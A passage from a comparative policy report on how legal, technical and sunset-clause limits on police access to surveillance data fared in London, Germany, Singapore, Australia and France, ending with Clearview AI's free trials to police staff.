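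It is harder to say how much the civil cameras add to the police's own. Before the 2015 decision, the Mayor of London cited the murder of a 16-year-old in Pimlico, in which plate data had been crucial in convicting five young men. But the police already had access to that evidence without the general feed from TfL, so although the case shows that plate readers are useful, it doesn't show that the police needed 1,300 more. Plate readers supported 33,000 investigations in London in 2020, but the police admit that they cannot quantify how much the readers contributed, which is also a weakness of San Diego's figures.

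The police could have used the failed upgrade to test how much the camera feed helped solve crimes. They lost the source of at least three-quarters of their reads almost at once, while the courts, the detectives and the law stayed much the same. Comparing solved crimes before and after would have been imperfect, because the pandemic had also changed crime and traffic, but it would have been better evidence than a list of successful cases. London's police instead based their request to restore the feed mainly on its general value and on examples.

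### Why the outcomes differed

Police demand for the data was similar in both countries, and the German police arguably had the stronger individual case. The main difference was who could approve sharing the data. London's mayor chairs TfL and oversees the Metropolitan Police, so one politician could approve the exchange for both sides. In Germany the decision belonged to parliament, and after 2004 neither the toll operator nor a judge could make an exception to the ban on sharing. Supporters of sharing there had to write a bill and defend it in public, whereas in London opponents had to go to court.

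Parliamentary control is only part of the explanation, as the French law shows. A determined German coalition could have repealed the bar quickly. The bar was easier to keep because the Bundestag had settled the matter before charging began, when no detective depended on the data. By 2022 London's police had used the cameras for 15 years, and the Mayor of London could warn that ending their access would significantly harm their ability to prevent and detect crime. German ministers could promise only a new benefit, and the gunman's arrest had shown that the police could get some of it another way.

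The politics of road charging probably mattered too. German motorists had reason to worry that the truck toll would one day include cars, and a promise that the police would never see the data made the toll easier to accept. In London, the congestion charge was already running when the police asked for the records, and the surveys suggested that most people did not mind. Khan's caution over the ULEZ cameras came after trust in the police had fallen and campaigners had threatened to sue. The mayor can still give the police access to the cameras without a vote in Parliament, once the required assessments are complete.

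## Contact-tracing data in Singapore, Australia and Germany

London's charging cameras and Germany's truck toll work so differently that it is hard to isolate the effect of the law. COVID-19 contact-tracing apps allow a closer comparison. Singapore, Australia and Germany adopted similar tools within about a year of each other, but their laws differed and they chose to store different data. Police sought data from three of the four systems compared here and got visitors' details from two of them.

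### Encounters and visits

Contact tracers look for people who were near an infected person, to warn or isolate them before they infect others. Some contact-tracing apps recorded encounters between people, and others recorded visits to places.

Singapore launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020. It used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to detect other phones with the app, and stored an encrypted record of each close contact. Singapore later handed out a small wearable token that did the same. Neither the app nor the token logged location, and both deleted records after 25 days. Vivian Balakrishnan, the responsible minister, explained in *TraceTogether Programme* (2020) that the records went to the health ministry only if the user tested positive.

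Australia's federal app, COVIDSafe, followed in April 2020 and worked much the same way. Singapore had published its app's code, which heavily influenced the Australian design, according to *Contact Tracing Apps*. Uploaded records went to a central database, the National COVIDSafe Data Store.

The other systems replaced the paper visitor list. A customer scanned a QR code at the door of a restaurant, and the system stored who had come and when. Singapore's SafeEntry sent these check-ins to a government server, according to an infographic by Smart Nation Singapore. In Western Australia, the state health department held the check-ins from the SafeWA app. In Germany, many health offices used luca, a private app that recorded each guest's name, address, telephone number and length of stay in encrypted form.

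Visit records are much more useful to detectives than encounter records. If detectives know where and when somebody died, a list of visitors to that place immediately gives them potential witnesses. To use encounter records, they have to start from a particular person's device, and they learn only whom that person was near, not where.

### Singapore's assurance and the murder inquiry

In June 2020 Minister Balakrishnan told parliament that TraceTogether data was only for contact tracing. According to the newsletter We, The Citizens, he said at a press conference that month that the data was "purely for contact-tracing. Period."

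No statute backed this assurance. On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told parliament in reply to a member's question that the police could obtain TraceTogether data under the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) (Tan, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). Section 20 of the code lets police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and it already covered bank and telephone records. The next day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), Balakrishnan admitted: "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." He also defended the power, arguing that police should be able to obtain any class of data when investigating murder or terrorism.

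The police had used the power once, after the fatal stabbing of a 38-year-old jogger in the Punggol district on 10 May 2020, which Mothership (2021) describes. Tan (2021) told parliament in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that the request produced nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. The killing came before Balakrishnan's assurance, but it is unclear whether the request did.

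The government brought in an urgent bill on 1 February, and parliament passed it the next day. In a letter to the UN, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) gave 1 March as the date it took effect. The law covered data from both TraceTogether and SafeEntry, including data collected earlier, and barred the police from using it except for seven categories of serious crime:

- using or possessing explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons unlawfully;
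- terrorism;
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately inflicting a life-threatening injury;
- drug offences that carry the death penalty;
- escaping from custody, if the escaper is likely to cause imminent harm;
- kidnapping and hostage-taking;
- serious sexual assault, such as rape.

The law barred the use of contact-tracing data to investigate crimes outside its list. Under the Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), this bar overrode every other law that allowed disclosure, and anyone who received an improper order could refuse it. An official who misused the data risked a fine of S$20,000 and two years in prison. Ministers could not add crimes to the list by regulation and would have needed another act to do so. Tan also promised that requests would come from an officer of at least inspector's rank and need the approval of the Criminal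 Investigation Department.

The law restricted the police, who could previously obtain the data to investigate any crime. But it also expressly allowed what the minister had ruled out in June 2020, contrary to what users who believed the minister had expected. Some members of parliament asked about Australia's stricter model, while others wanted to add crimes such as molestation. Tan replied that Singapore's good safety record reflected its own choices about law enforcement.

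The original assurance is graded here as bypassed because the police had a route to the data that it did not cover. As far as anyone knows, the February 2021 law was never tested. In April 2022 the home affairs minister confirmed that the police had made no second request for TraceTogether data (Shanmugam, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*). That answer did not cover SafeEntry, whose visit records would have been more useful to the police.

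### The effect on trust and use

The enrolment figures show little sign that the disclosure damaged trust. In the following month, 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while more than 390,000 joined (Mothership, 2021). Participation rose from 78 per cent in early January to about 92 per cent of people over the age of six by the end of April, when only 1,155 users had asked to leave (Balakrishnan, *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*, 2021). About 5,900 left between January 2021 and April 2022 (Teo, *Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme*, 2022).

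These figures are a poor measure of trust because the government had announced in October 2020 that people would need TraceTogether to enter public venues, so even those who objected to police access had a reason to enrol. Enrolment also overstates use. *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good* (Siew, 2021) mentions reports of people who switched the app off after checking in, which would stop it from recording contacts inside the venue.

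Huang, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*, surveyed 4,097 people at a Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021 and scored the words they used to describe their concerns about contact-tracing technology. The average score was lowest in January 2021, when news of police access broke, even as more respondents reported using TraceTogether. In the last two months of the survey, about 16 per cent of phrases about data security referred to the Criminal Procedure Code.

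The timing suggests that the disclosure worsened opinion, though different people answered in each period and the study had no comparison group. Hospital patients and their carers may also have had more reason than others to accept the app. Another study, *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, combined surveys with interviews and found that people who trusted the government saw more benefit in TraceTogether and worried less about privacy. A 24-year-old interviewee who distrusted the government feared being tracked at home and mentioned the public backlash over police access.

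### COVIDSafe and SafeWA

Australia's federal parliament acted sooner, adding Part VIIIA to the Privacy Act less than three weeks after COVIDSafe's launch. Part VIIIA limited the data to contact tracing and made other uses a crime, with narrow exceptions such as enforcing Part VIIIA itself. It also made it an offence to upload a person's data without consent or to make anyone download the app. The privacy commissioner could now inspect state health authorities and had to refer suspected offences to the federal police or prosecutors.

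The commissioner's first report, *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2020* (Falk, 2020), records 11 enquiries and no complaints. An estate agent and a sports body stopped practices that may have broken the law after the commissioner's office contacted them. According to the report, the inspector-general who oversees six of Australia's intelligence and security agencies found that agencies had collected COVIDSafe data "incidentally", while lawfully collecting something else, but had no evidence that they had decrypted, accessed or used it.

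Part VIIIA allowed this kind of incidental collection. The inspector-general's office told iTnews that it could happen when agencies carried out warrants (*COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months*). For example, an agency that copies a suspect's whole phone will also copy the app's encrypted records. The collection continued during the period covered by the OAIC's *COVIDSafe Report November 2021–May 2022*, again with no evidence of deliberate targeting or use. The public has to rely on the inspector-general for this information because nobody else can see what the agencies hold. No police force is known to have sought COVIDSafe data, so the federal ban on police use was never tested.

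The ban covered only the federal app. In Western Australia, registration at many venues became compulsory in December 2020, and the state promised people that it would use their check-ins only for contact tracing. Police then served two notices on the health department for SafeWA data, as the Armidale Express' *WA police accessed contact tracing data* reports. They were looking for witnesses to the fatal shooting of Nick Martin, a senior member of the Rebels motorcycle gang, at a Perth racetrack that December, and to a serious stabbing in March 2021. Police commissioner Chris Dawson made no apology for the decision, according to the Batemans Bay Post's *Top WA cop defends accessing tracing data*.

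The state government knew about the access in April but did not tell the public until mid-June. The Australian Privacy Foundation's *Police debacle leaves the McGowan government battling to rebuild public trust* (2021) criticised this delay. The government had asked the police to stop, but they refused. The premier, Mark McGowan, told the state parliament that the police commissioner considered access lawful unless a law expressly forbade it (iTnews, *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*). The government said it had always intended the registers for contact tracing alone (iTnews, *WA moves to plug legislative gaps after cops access check-in app data*), but it had not written this into law. Parliament did so in June, after the police had already accessed the data.

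### The simulated infection in Mainz

Germany already had a law restricting the use of contact data when police used data from luca. Early in the pandemic, many restaurants had told guests that their details were only for contact tracing, while police were taking an interest in the lists. *Die Verwendung von Corona-Gästelisten zur Strafverfolgung* (Niedernhuber 2020) discusses the use of these lists in criminal investigations. In November 2020 the Bundestag added section 28a to the Infection Protection Act. Section 28a(4) allowed contact data to be used only for contact tracing, much as the toll statute restricts truck data, and required its deletion after four weeks.

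As a technical safeguard, Luca also encrypted each visit twice, so reading the record required both the venue's key and the health office's. Police who seized the company's server would therefore have found no readable visit records. LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021), the data protection authority of a neighbouring state, examined this arrangement, in which health offices request the data when they suspect an infection. In a promotional sheet, Luca promised that data would be decrypted only in the event of an infection.

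On 29 November 2021, a 39-year-old man had a fatal fall as he left a restaurant in Mainz. To find witnesses, police and prosecutors asked the local health office for the restaurant's data from the luca app. Murphy (2022) reports in *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* that the health office simulated an infection at the restaurant at their request. The app's operator then supplied the records of 21 people, and the health office passed them to the investigators, who contacted and questioned the guests.

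The health office was supposed to protect the data from the police, but it used its access on their behalf. This did not require breaking the encryption, because the software released data when an infection was reported and could not distinguish a real infection from an invented one.

The authorities later conceded that this was unlawful, and the prosecutors apologised, according to The Local's *German police under fire for using tracing app to find witnesses* (2022). The state's data protection commissioner opened supervisory proceedings. The commissioner was particularly worried that both the prosecutors and the health office had mishandled a year-old legal change, according to the statement *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der Luca-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) reports that politicians feared the affair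 would help the movement against pandemic restrictions.

In March 2022 the state's justice minister gave the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz a report on prosecutors' access to contact data. It listed other investigations besides the one in Mainz, including one into an attempted killing in a bar in Trier and another into gang theft in Neuwied. After a man insulted a waitress in a Mainz sports bar, police identified him from the paper contact form he had filled in. The file does not record whether police asked for the form or the waitress offered it. Because paper forms were not encrypted, only the legal bar protected the data on them.

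Bavaria had the same federal law and reported no known luca cases to the Bayerischer Landtag. In July 2021 the injured owner of a bar there gave officers a page of the guest list without being asked, believing it contained an attacker's name. The police did not use it. Bavaria had instructed its forces in writing and in meetings on the ban on police use of contact-tracing data, which may explain the difference, although Bavarian police may also have had fewer occasions to want the data. In Germany as a whole, police complied with the ban only after it had been breached.

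### Law, design and the holder of the key

| System | What it stored | Legal limit on police use | Known access |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | encounters, on the user's device unless uploaded | serious crimes only, from March 2021 | one police request, nothing useful |
| COVIDSafe | encounters, on the user's device unless uploaded | barred from May 2020 | incidental collection by intelligence agencies |
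| SafeWA | visits, held by the health department | barred from June 2021 | two police investigations |
| luca | visits, encrypted, readable by health offices | barred from November 2020 | 21 people's data in Mainz |

Police access seems to have depended most on what each system stored. Police got usable lists of people only from systems that recorded visits, despite a legal ban in Germany and with no such ban in Western Australia. Apple and Google's Bluetooth system, which Germany's official Corona-Warn-App used, did not track locations, so 9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) concludes that nobody could have abused it as the Mainz authorities abused luca. The same design also prevented health offices from using the system to find everyone at a crowded party.

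Encryption was a weaker limit, since it only determined whose cooperation the police needed. TraceTogether's records were also encrypted, but the government could decrypt them, so police could still have used the records on a phone or token they obtained with a production order.

The effect of law is harder to isolate. COVIDSafe had a strict ban and no known police access, but it also had little to offer detectives. When the privacy commissioner's staff examined the eight state and territory health authorities, only three had accessed any of its data. The clearest evidence comes from Western Australia, where the police had refused a request from their own government and only legislation closed off the data. A law also gives conscientious officials a reason to refuse access, but in Mainz the officials who held the key did not use it, and the guests had no way to refuse on their behalf.

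### Deletion and repeal

Deletion could not have prevented the Mainz case, because the police wanted records that were days or weeks old, and contact tracers needed records of the same age. Rolling deletion stops detectives from searching year-old visit records when a new suspect emerges, and a final deletion ends the risk permanently.

Australia's health minister declared COVIDSafe unnecessary on 16 August 2022. The privacy commissioner then checked that the health department had stopped collecting data and had emptied the central database (Falk, *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2022*). According to the same report, the three health authorities had copied app data into their own paper or electronic records, which the check did not cover. It is less clear what happened to SafeWA's records or to the details of the 21 guests in Mainz.

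Singapore deleted its TraceTogether and SafeEntry data by 1 February 2024, except for data from the Punggol murder case, and dismantled the servers. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) called for a public audit, since people had only the government's word for the deletion. The police will keep the Punggol data indefinitely because the person convicted might challenge the verdict years later and the police might have to disclose it (MDDI, *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*, 2024). This is a reasonable ground even if the data did not help the investigation, because it could still matter to the defence.

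The *Infectious Diseases (Amendment) Act 2024* then repealed the 2021 restrictions, along with the list of serious crimes, from 9 April 2024. The health minister, Ong Ye Kung, argued in a speech on the bill (2024) that the rules had nothing left to protect and would be obsolete by the next pandemic, when the government would return to parliament with new legislation "if necessary". The repeal did not expose the old records because they had already been deleted. But unless parliament legislates again in time, the police could use their general power to demand data from the next tracing app as soon as it launches, as they could with TraceTogether.

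## France: a temporary video analysis law renewed twice

A French law of May 2023 allowed algorithmic video surveillance until 31 March 2025. This software analyses camera images to flag predefined events, such as a crowd surge or an abandoned bag. Parliament has since renewed the permission twice, and it now runs to 31 December 2030 and covers many more places.

The French trial was a security project from the start, rather than a civilian tool later put to security use. The software ran on existing security cameras, and its stated purpose was to protect large events from terrorism and serious violence. This report includes the trial because it is the clearest test of a sunset clause and because its scope widened from events to permanent sites.

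### What the software could look for

Article 10 of the 2023 law on the Paris Olympics covered sporting, recreational and cultural events that were especially exposed to terrorism or serious attacks on people because of the crowds they drew or the circumstances. A risk to property alone was not enough. The software could analyse images from the venues, their surroundings and public transport. The trial extended beyond the Games, and La Quadrature du Net notes that the authorities also found the required level of risk at Taylor Swift concerts, Paris Saint-Germain football matches and the NRJ Music Awards.

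The law left the list of situations to a government decree, on which the CNIL, France's data protection authority, first had to give an opinion. The decree of August 2023 named eight:

- an abandoned object;
- the presence or use of a weapon;
- a person or vehicle moving against the normal direction of traffic;
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
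- a crowd movement;
- too many people in one place;
- a fire breaking out.

Some of these events are much easier to define in software than others. An operator can draw a line on the image and set an alert for anyone who crosses it. "Crowd movement" is vaguer, because thousands of people leave a stadium after every match, nearly always safely.

When the software detected one of the eight situations, it alerted an operator, who looked at the image and decided whether anyone should respond. The alert could lead to action by the national or municipal police, the gendarmerie, the fire service, or the security staff of the national railway (SNCF) and the Paris transport operator (RATP). An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. The law also banned facial recognition, any other biometric identification, and automated links with other databases of personal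 data.

Each use needed authorisation from the prefect, who represents the state in each département. The prefect had to specify the event, the area, the reasons and the duration, which could not exceed one month without renewal. In Paris, the prefect of police, who heads the city's police, decided whether the police could use the software. Anyone affected could challenge the decision in an administrative court, including through an urgent procedure. The public was entitled to advance notice unless the circumstances ruled it out or notice would defeat the purpose.

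The CNIL's opinion on the decree did not bind the government, but the authority could act against uses that the law did not cover. In one case, it found that existing law did not allow software to detect intrusions at school entrances. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected complaints that the CNIL had followed a faulty procedure and given too few reasons. It is less clear how common such uses are. During a debate recorded by the Assemblée nationale (2025), the lower house of parliament, an opponent of the trial said that some cities had already acquired video analysis illegally.

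### Why the Constitutional Council accepted it

Parliament adopted the law on 12 April 2023, and more than 60 deputies referred it to the Constitutional Council five days later, according to the Council's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). The deputies argued that the trial would outlast the Paralympics by more than six months, that the law did not define what the software could detect, and that some detection would inevitably require biometric data.

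In *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), the Conseil constitutionnel accepted that the software did not change how the cameras collected images, but found that systematic automated analysis considerably increases the number and precision of the facts that someone can extract from them. A city that adds such software to its existing cameras therefore intrudes further on people's privacy and needs particular safeguards.

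The Council found those safeguards in the text. The trial was meant to prevent serious harm to people at events with particular risks. A prefect had to justify each use, and a judge could suspend it. The software could only raise an alert, and humans controlled it throughout. Its developers had to be able to verify its criteria and correct biases.

The Council relied on the legal definition of biometrics, which covers physical or behavioural characteristics that can uniquely identify a person. Software can detect that someone is lying on a platform without identifying them. The Council left it to the government to choose only situations that software could detect in this way. This answers the complaint about identification, but not the broader objection that a machine is assessing the behaviour of everyone in view, nearly all of whom have done nothing unusual.

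The complaint about duration failed because the French constitution allows parliament to pass experimental laws if they are limited in purpose and time. Parliament had set a precise end date and had never intended the trial only for the Games.

The ruling added two conditions. First, the law allowed prefects to end an authorisation once it was no longer justified, and the Council interpreted this as requiring them to do so immediately. Second, if parliament wanted to make the system permanent beyond the expiry date, it would have to act on the evaluation's findings, weighing the intrusion on privacy against how well the software had prevented harm. The Council could then examine the system's constitutionality again.

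This second condition applied to a decision to make the system permanent ("pérenniser"), but the ruling did not specify what parliament had to show to extend the experiment.

### The evaluation

A committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a senior figure from the Conseil d'État, delivered its evaluation in January 2025. It found that the software's performance varied widely with the situation, the operator, the surroundings, and the quality and position of the cameras. The software did best at detecting intrusions into forbidden areas and movement against the flow, which depend on simple rules about space. It was less reliable at judging crowd density, partly because it had trouble counting people in large crowds. Crowd movements proved hard to define.

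The software gave some of its worst results when detecting abandoned objects. It raised 270 such alerts on the SNCF's cameras, of which about 167 (62 per cent) were false. Staff considered only 21 relevant, or about one in 13. The remaining 80 or so were not clearly false but were not useful either.

Whether that is a bad result depends on how much of a problem false alerts are for operators. If an operator needs five seconds to see that the "abandoned object" is a bench, 12 unnecessary checks are a reasonable amount of work to find one suspect bag. False alerts are a bigger problem if they come during a busy evening or if staff learn to ignore them. The count of alerts also leaves out the bags that the software missed, and it doesn't show whether an operator would have noticed the 21 relevant cases without help.

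The police judged the trial more favourably. Laurent Nuñez, then the prefect of police in Paris, told deputies in September 2024 that the results were positive and supported an extension. Operators cannot watch hundreds of screens at once, so even unreliable software may draw their attention to a camera nobody was watching. This argument is reasonable for the situations in which the software worked well, but weaker for the others. Nuñez was also assessing a tool that he had authorised and his own force had used. He later became interior minister and sponsored the law that extended the trial to 2030.

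Supporters also argued that the trial had been too short to judge. The authorities first used the software at real events in April 2024, less than a year before the law expired. A deputy who had held hearings on security for the 2030 Winter Games told the Assemblée nationale's law committee that time had run short in 2024, and that the evaluations by the Vigouroux committee and by deputies Martineau and Peu did not allow a firm conclusion.

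Time was short, but a longer trial would not fix every problem with the evidence. It would produce more alerts to count, but without a comparison they would not show an effect on safety, just as San Diego's arrest totals did not show an effect on crime. Even a good study of Paris would be of limited use in planning for the Alps. According to another Assemblée nationale paper, on the bill for the 2030 Games, the lessons of 2024 are not fully transferable. The paper also links the government's concern to the sabotage of several high-speed railway lines the night before the 2024 opening ceremony. That threat was serious, but software that monitors crowds at venues could have done little about it.

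### The extension that came in the wrong bill

The government's first attempt to prolong the trial failed. Parliament added an extension to a bill on public transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025. Under article 45 of the constitution, an amendment at first reading needs at least an indirect link to the bill. La Quadrature du Net (2025) explains in a submission on a later law that the Council found no such link, even though the trial had taken place partly on public transport.

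The ruling did not concern the merits of video analysis or draw on the findings of the Vigouroux committee, which had reported three months earlier. Parliament could still pass the same extension in a suitable bill. The law had expired on 31 March, more than three weeks before the decision, so the extension would have revived the trial instead of continuing it.

The sunset clause therefore worked for a time. For almost a year, from the expiry until 20 March 2026, the police had no legal basis for using the software at events. This effect is stronger than critics of such clauses might expect, and the rule on amendments contributed as much to it as the end date did. But the cameras stayed up, and parliament could copy the old text.

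### Renewal for the 2030 Games

Article 35 of the next bill, on the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps, brought the trial back, and this time the provision was related to the bill's subject. Opponents proposed amendments in December 2025 to remove it. One objection was that private companies wrote the algorithms and ran the systems, leaving public authorities with no real control. The law committee of the Assemblée nationale questioned the CNIL's president, Marie-Laure Denis, the morning after deputies debated article 35.

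Deputies made one change to the safeguards, specifying some of the subjects that operator training must cover. The law of 20 March 2026 postponed the end date to 31 December 2027.

That date is odd for a law about the 2030 Games, because the trial would have ended more than two years before they began. The date can be defended as giving time to gather the evidence missing in 2025 before deciding what to do in 2030. The evaluation's main role in the vote supports this reading. The deputy who presented the security provisions to the law committee attributed its uncertain results to the short trial, so an inconclusive study became a reason to continue. By the same reasoning, parliament should have waited for new results before it extended the trial again.

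It did not wait. The Senate debated the next extension on 20 May 2026, two months after the first had become law.

### RIPOST: from events to buildings

The second renewal was part of the RIPOST law, a wide-ranging law-and-order package whose plate-reader provisions are also covered in the account of road charging. The Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates aux phénomènes troublant* (2026) gives the relevant article's title as the "extension and widening" of the experiment, so Parliament was open about expanding it.

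The extension was article 19 of the bill and became article 50 of the final law. The Assemblée nationale's *Réponses immédiates aux phénomènes troublant l’ordre public, la sécurité et la tranquillité* (2026) contains the wording agreed by a joint committee of both houses. That wording extends the trial to 31 December 2030 and widens it to include buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious attacks on people. The exposure can be permanent, because of the nature of the site, or result from exceptional circumstances. The interior minister draws up the list of sites, and the software can also analyse images from the area around them.

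The length of an authorisation depends on the place.

| Place or camera | Longest authorisation |
|---|---|
| Events, their surroundings and public transport | one month, renewable |
| Listed sites under a permanent risk | as long as the permission for the cameras themselves |
| Listed sites at risk because of exceptional circumstances | as long as the circumstances should last, up to three months, renewable |
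| Cameras on aircraft, including drones | as long as the permission for those cameras |

La Quadrature du Net describes the new limit as three months, renewable for as long as the threat persists, and warns that this could make the surveillance almost permanent. The joint committee's text goes further for sites under a permanent risk. French camera permits normally last up to five years, so a prefect could approve video analysis at such a site once and not have to reconsider it until the trial ends. The Constitutional Council cited monthly renewal as one of the safeguards in 2023, but it no longer applies to these sites.

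Two smaller changes also matter. The 2023 law covered sporting, recreational and cultural events, and the new text adds "events" without an adjective. A summit or a trade fair would now seem to qualify, and perhaps a political rally, if exposed to the same risks. The text also requires prefects to suspend an authorisation as soon as its conditions are no longer met. The Council's 2023 reservation was similar, but it required prefects to end the authorisation, and a suspended one is easier to revive.

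The evaluation provided little evidence about the broader scope, because the first trial had examined temporary use at events, mostly with extra staff on duty. Supporters can argue that a station or a monument may face the same threat every day of the year, and that it would be strange to protect a concert hall during one show and not the next. Both renewals also kept the limits on purpose and method, including the ban on facial recognition. But these are arguments for a different policy from the one tested. If the aim was to collect better evidence, parliament could have extended the first trial without adding permanent sites.

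### How parliament used the evidence

The extension was contested in the lower house, the Assemblée nationale. One amendment would have deleted the article, and its supporters objected to both the new end date and the inclusion of buildings. Another, from the right-wing UDR group, sought to "restore" the Senate's version, which implies that the extension had been removed from the text at some stage. The government tabled its own amendment with the 2030 date.

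Both left-wing groups that tried to keep the 2027 date cited the trial's record. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, from the Green group, argued that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software was effective. Fégné, Garot and colleagues, from the Socialist group, pointed to the results known by then. In its amendment at the Assemblée nationale, the UDR group called the software operationally useful.

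The disagreement was partly about the burden of proof. The Greens treated the lack of good evidence as a reason to stop, which is how a sunset clause is supposed to work, but supporters of renewal could treat it as a reason to keep trying. The 2023 law required an evaluation but did not define failure. It set no minimum share of useful alerts and no maximum rate of false ones, and it did not list situations to drop if the software could not detect them. All eight situations therefore remained open to the government in 2026, regardless of how well the software had detected each one.

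On 21 July 2026 the lower house adopted the final text of the bill, the Assemblée nationale's *Texte adopté n° 340* (2026). The Constitutional Council ruled on 14 August. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported that the council had upheld most of the law and struck down several provisions. The council did not strike down Article 50. The law had appeared in the official journal by 1 September, according to Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026).

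The condition from 2023 has thus not yet had its intended effect. As long as parliament calls the system experimental, it can avoid having to justify permanent use on the basis of the evaluation. If the trial runs until its new end date, it will end more than seven and a half years after the original law, which was supposed to run for less than two. La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of small steps, in which each vote makes only a modest change to an existing arrangement. The sequence fits that description, but it does not prove that anyone planned it in 2023.

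Under the grades used here, the sunset clause and the restriction to events both count as loosened by law. The ban on facial recognition is largely untested, because no one is known to have tried to identify people with the trial's software. The CNIL will again have a role in any new decree. On 9 September 2026, La Quadrature du Net reported that the list of buildings was still unknown and asked whether the evaluation committee would continue its work.

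The 2023 law has also become a model for other laws. RIPOST created a separate five-year trial of cameras on motorway maintenance vehicles, with software that analyses the paths and speeds of approaching traffic to warn crews of a collision. The trial has a clear civilian purpose, and RIPOST repeats the 2023 law's ban on facial recognition and on links to other databases. It also requires an evaluation at least six months before the trial ends, which should give parliament time to read it.

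### The bill for shops

Paul Midy, a deputy from President Macron's party, has tried to extend video analysis to shops. Since 1995, French law has allowed cameras in public premises particularly exposed to assault or theft, according to an Assemblée nationale committee report. Midy's bill would let software analyse the cameras' images in real time to prevent theft.

*Amendement n° CL28* (Midy, 2026) turned the proposal into an experiment lasting until 31 December 2031. The law committee accepted the amendment, and its version of the text covered any place open to the public with a particular risk of assault or theft (Assemblée nationale, *Protection des commerçants par l’usage d’outils numériques*, 2026). The full house then adopted a provisional text that covers only retail shops, supermarkets and shopping centres and ends the experiment on 31 December 2027, which was also the main trial's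 end date at the time.

An amendment at the Assemblée nationale proposed safeguards modelled on those in the Olympic law: a decree issued after an opinion from the CNIL, rules on who could see the alerts and how those people would be trained, and an evaluation report that the government would publish online.

The purpose is quite different, however. When the Constitutional Council accepted the Olympic trial, it noted that the trial excluded cases in which only property was at risk, and shoplifting usually puts only property at risk. Most of the people watching the alerts would be private employees instead of police officers or public transport staff. Copying the first law's procedural safeguards would not by itself reproduce the balance that the Council had approved.

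The bill has not become law. Midy tried to insert its content into RIPOST, but the joint committee removed the amendment. La Quadrature du Net reports that many shops already use such software, including products from the French company Veesion, although the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have found it illegal. A trial would legalise an existing practice in those shops, where researchers would find it hard to establish how much theft there had been without the software.

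## Commercial trials: Clearview AI and Flock Safety

Thousands of police officers and other public employees in the United States tried face recognition with little formality, by signing up for free trials from Clearview AI, a New York company. Flock Safety, the Atlanta company that supplied San Diego's plate readers, sold cameras to neighbourhood associations and shops as well as to towns, and linked them in a network that officers in other states could search. A town that voted for a few cameras on its own roads could therefore join a national system without realising it.

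### Clearview's free trials

Clearview began in 2017 as SmartCheckr, a tool for tracking people across social media, and turned to face recognition a year later. Its software compares a photograph with images that the company copied without permission from sites such as Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. By 2021 Clearview claimed to have more than 3 billion images. People had posted these pictures for friends or colleagues, so every police search used them for a new purpose.

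Clearview approached individual employees directly, rather than going through a police department's normal budgeting and purchasing process for face recognition. BuzzFeed News, which obtained the company's emails and marketing material through more than 140 public records requests, found that Clearview offered trials to seemingly anyone with a police or government email address. Most trials allowed unlimited searches for 30 days. Clearview told officers to "run wild" and encouraged them to test the software on friends and family. It hoped that those who liked the software would persuade their departments to pay for it, a sales method that office software companies also use.

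In 2021 BuzzFeed News published a list of 1,803 publicly funded agencies whose staff had apparently run at least one Clearview search by February 2020. More than 7,000 people had run almost 340,000 searches. A confidential source gave reporters the data, which went back to 2018. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data, so the reporters contacted every agency. Of these, 337 confirmed that employees had tested or used the software, 210 denied it, and 1,159 did not answer the question.

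The list is good evidence of how widely the trials spread, but not of how many forces used Clearview in investigations. Some searches were trade-show demonstrations or officers looking up a colleague. BuzzFeed News' *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool* warns that a listing does not prove that an agency used the software or that its managers approved. Denials are unreliable too, because 69 organisations denied any use and then discovered that their employees had tried it. Another set of documents that BuzzFeed News reviewed covered 2,228 organisations, including private companies, and nearly 500,000 searches.

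Officials at 34 public bodies said they had found employees using Clearview without approval. In Chula Vista, California, a police captain insisted that officers could not sign up for such a service on their own, then learned that a few had done so in 2019. The breach was more serious in Alameda, in the San Francisco Bay Area, where police continued to use Clearview until at least February 2020, although the city council had banned face recognition in December 2019. The council did not know about the accounts, and the city had no contract to cancel. This report grades the ban as bypassed.

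After March 2020, Clearview began to require a superior's approval for a trial and an administrator to monitor use. In 2021 it also required officers to enter a case number before searching. Reason, a libertarian magazine, pointed out that such controls work only if police leaders know about the software and check how officers use it. Utah's legislature went further that year with a bill that banned state agencies from accepting free trials of face recognition, required a written request for each search, and limited searches to felonies and life-or-death situations.

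Clearview's co-founder, Hoan Ton-That, compared the product to a search engine for public information and argued that the US constitution's free speech protection covers it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and two local police forces told BuzzFeed News that they had used the product to identify people who prey on children. Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) announced that an operation with a child protection group had located 34 missing children and teenagers.

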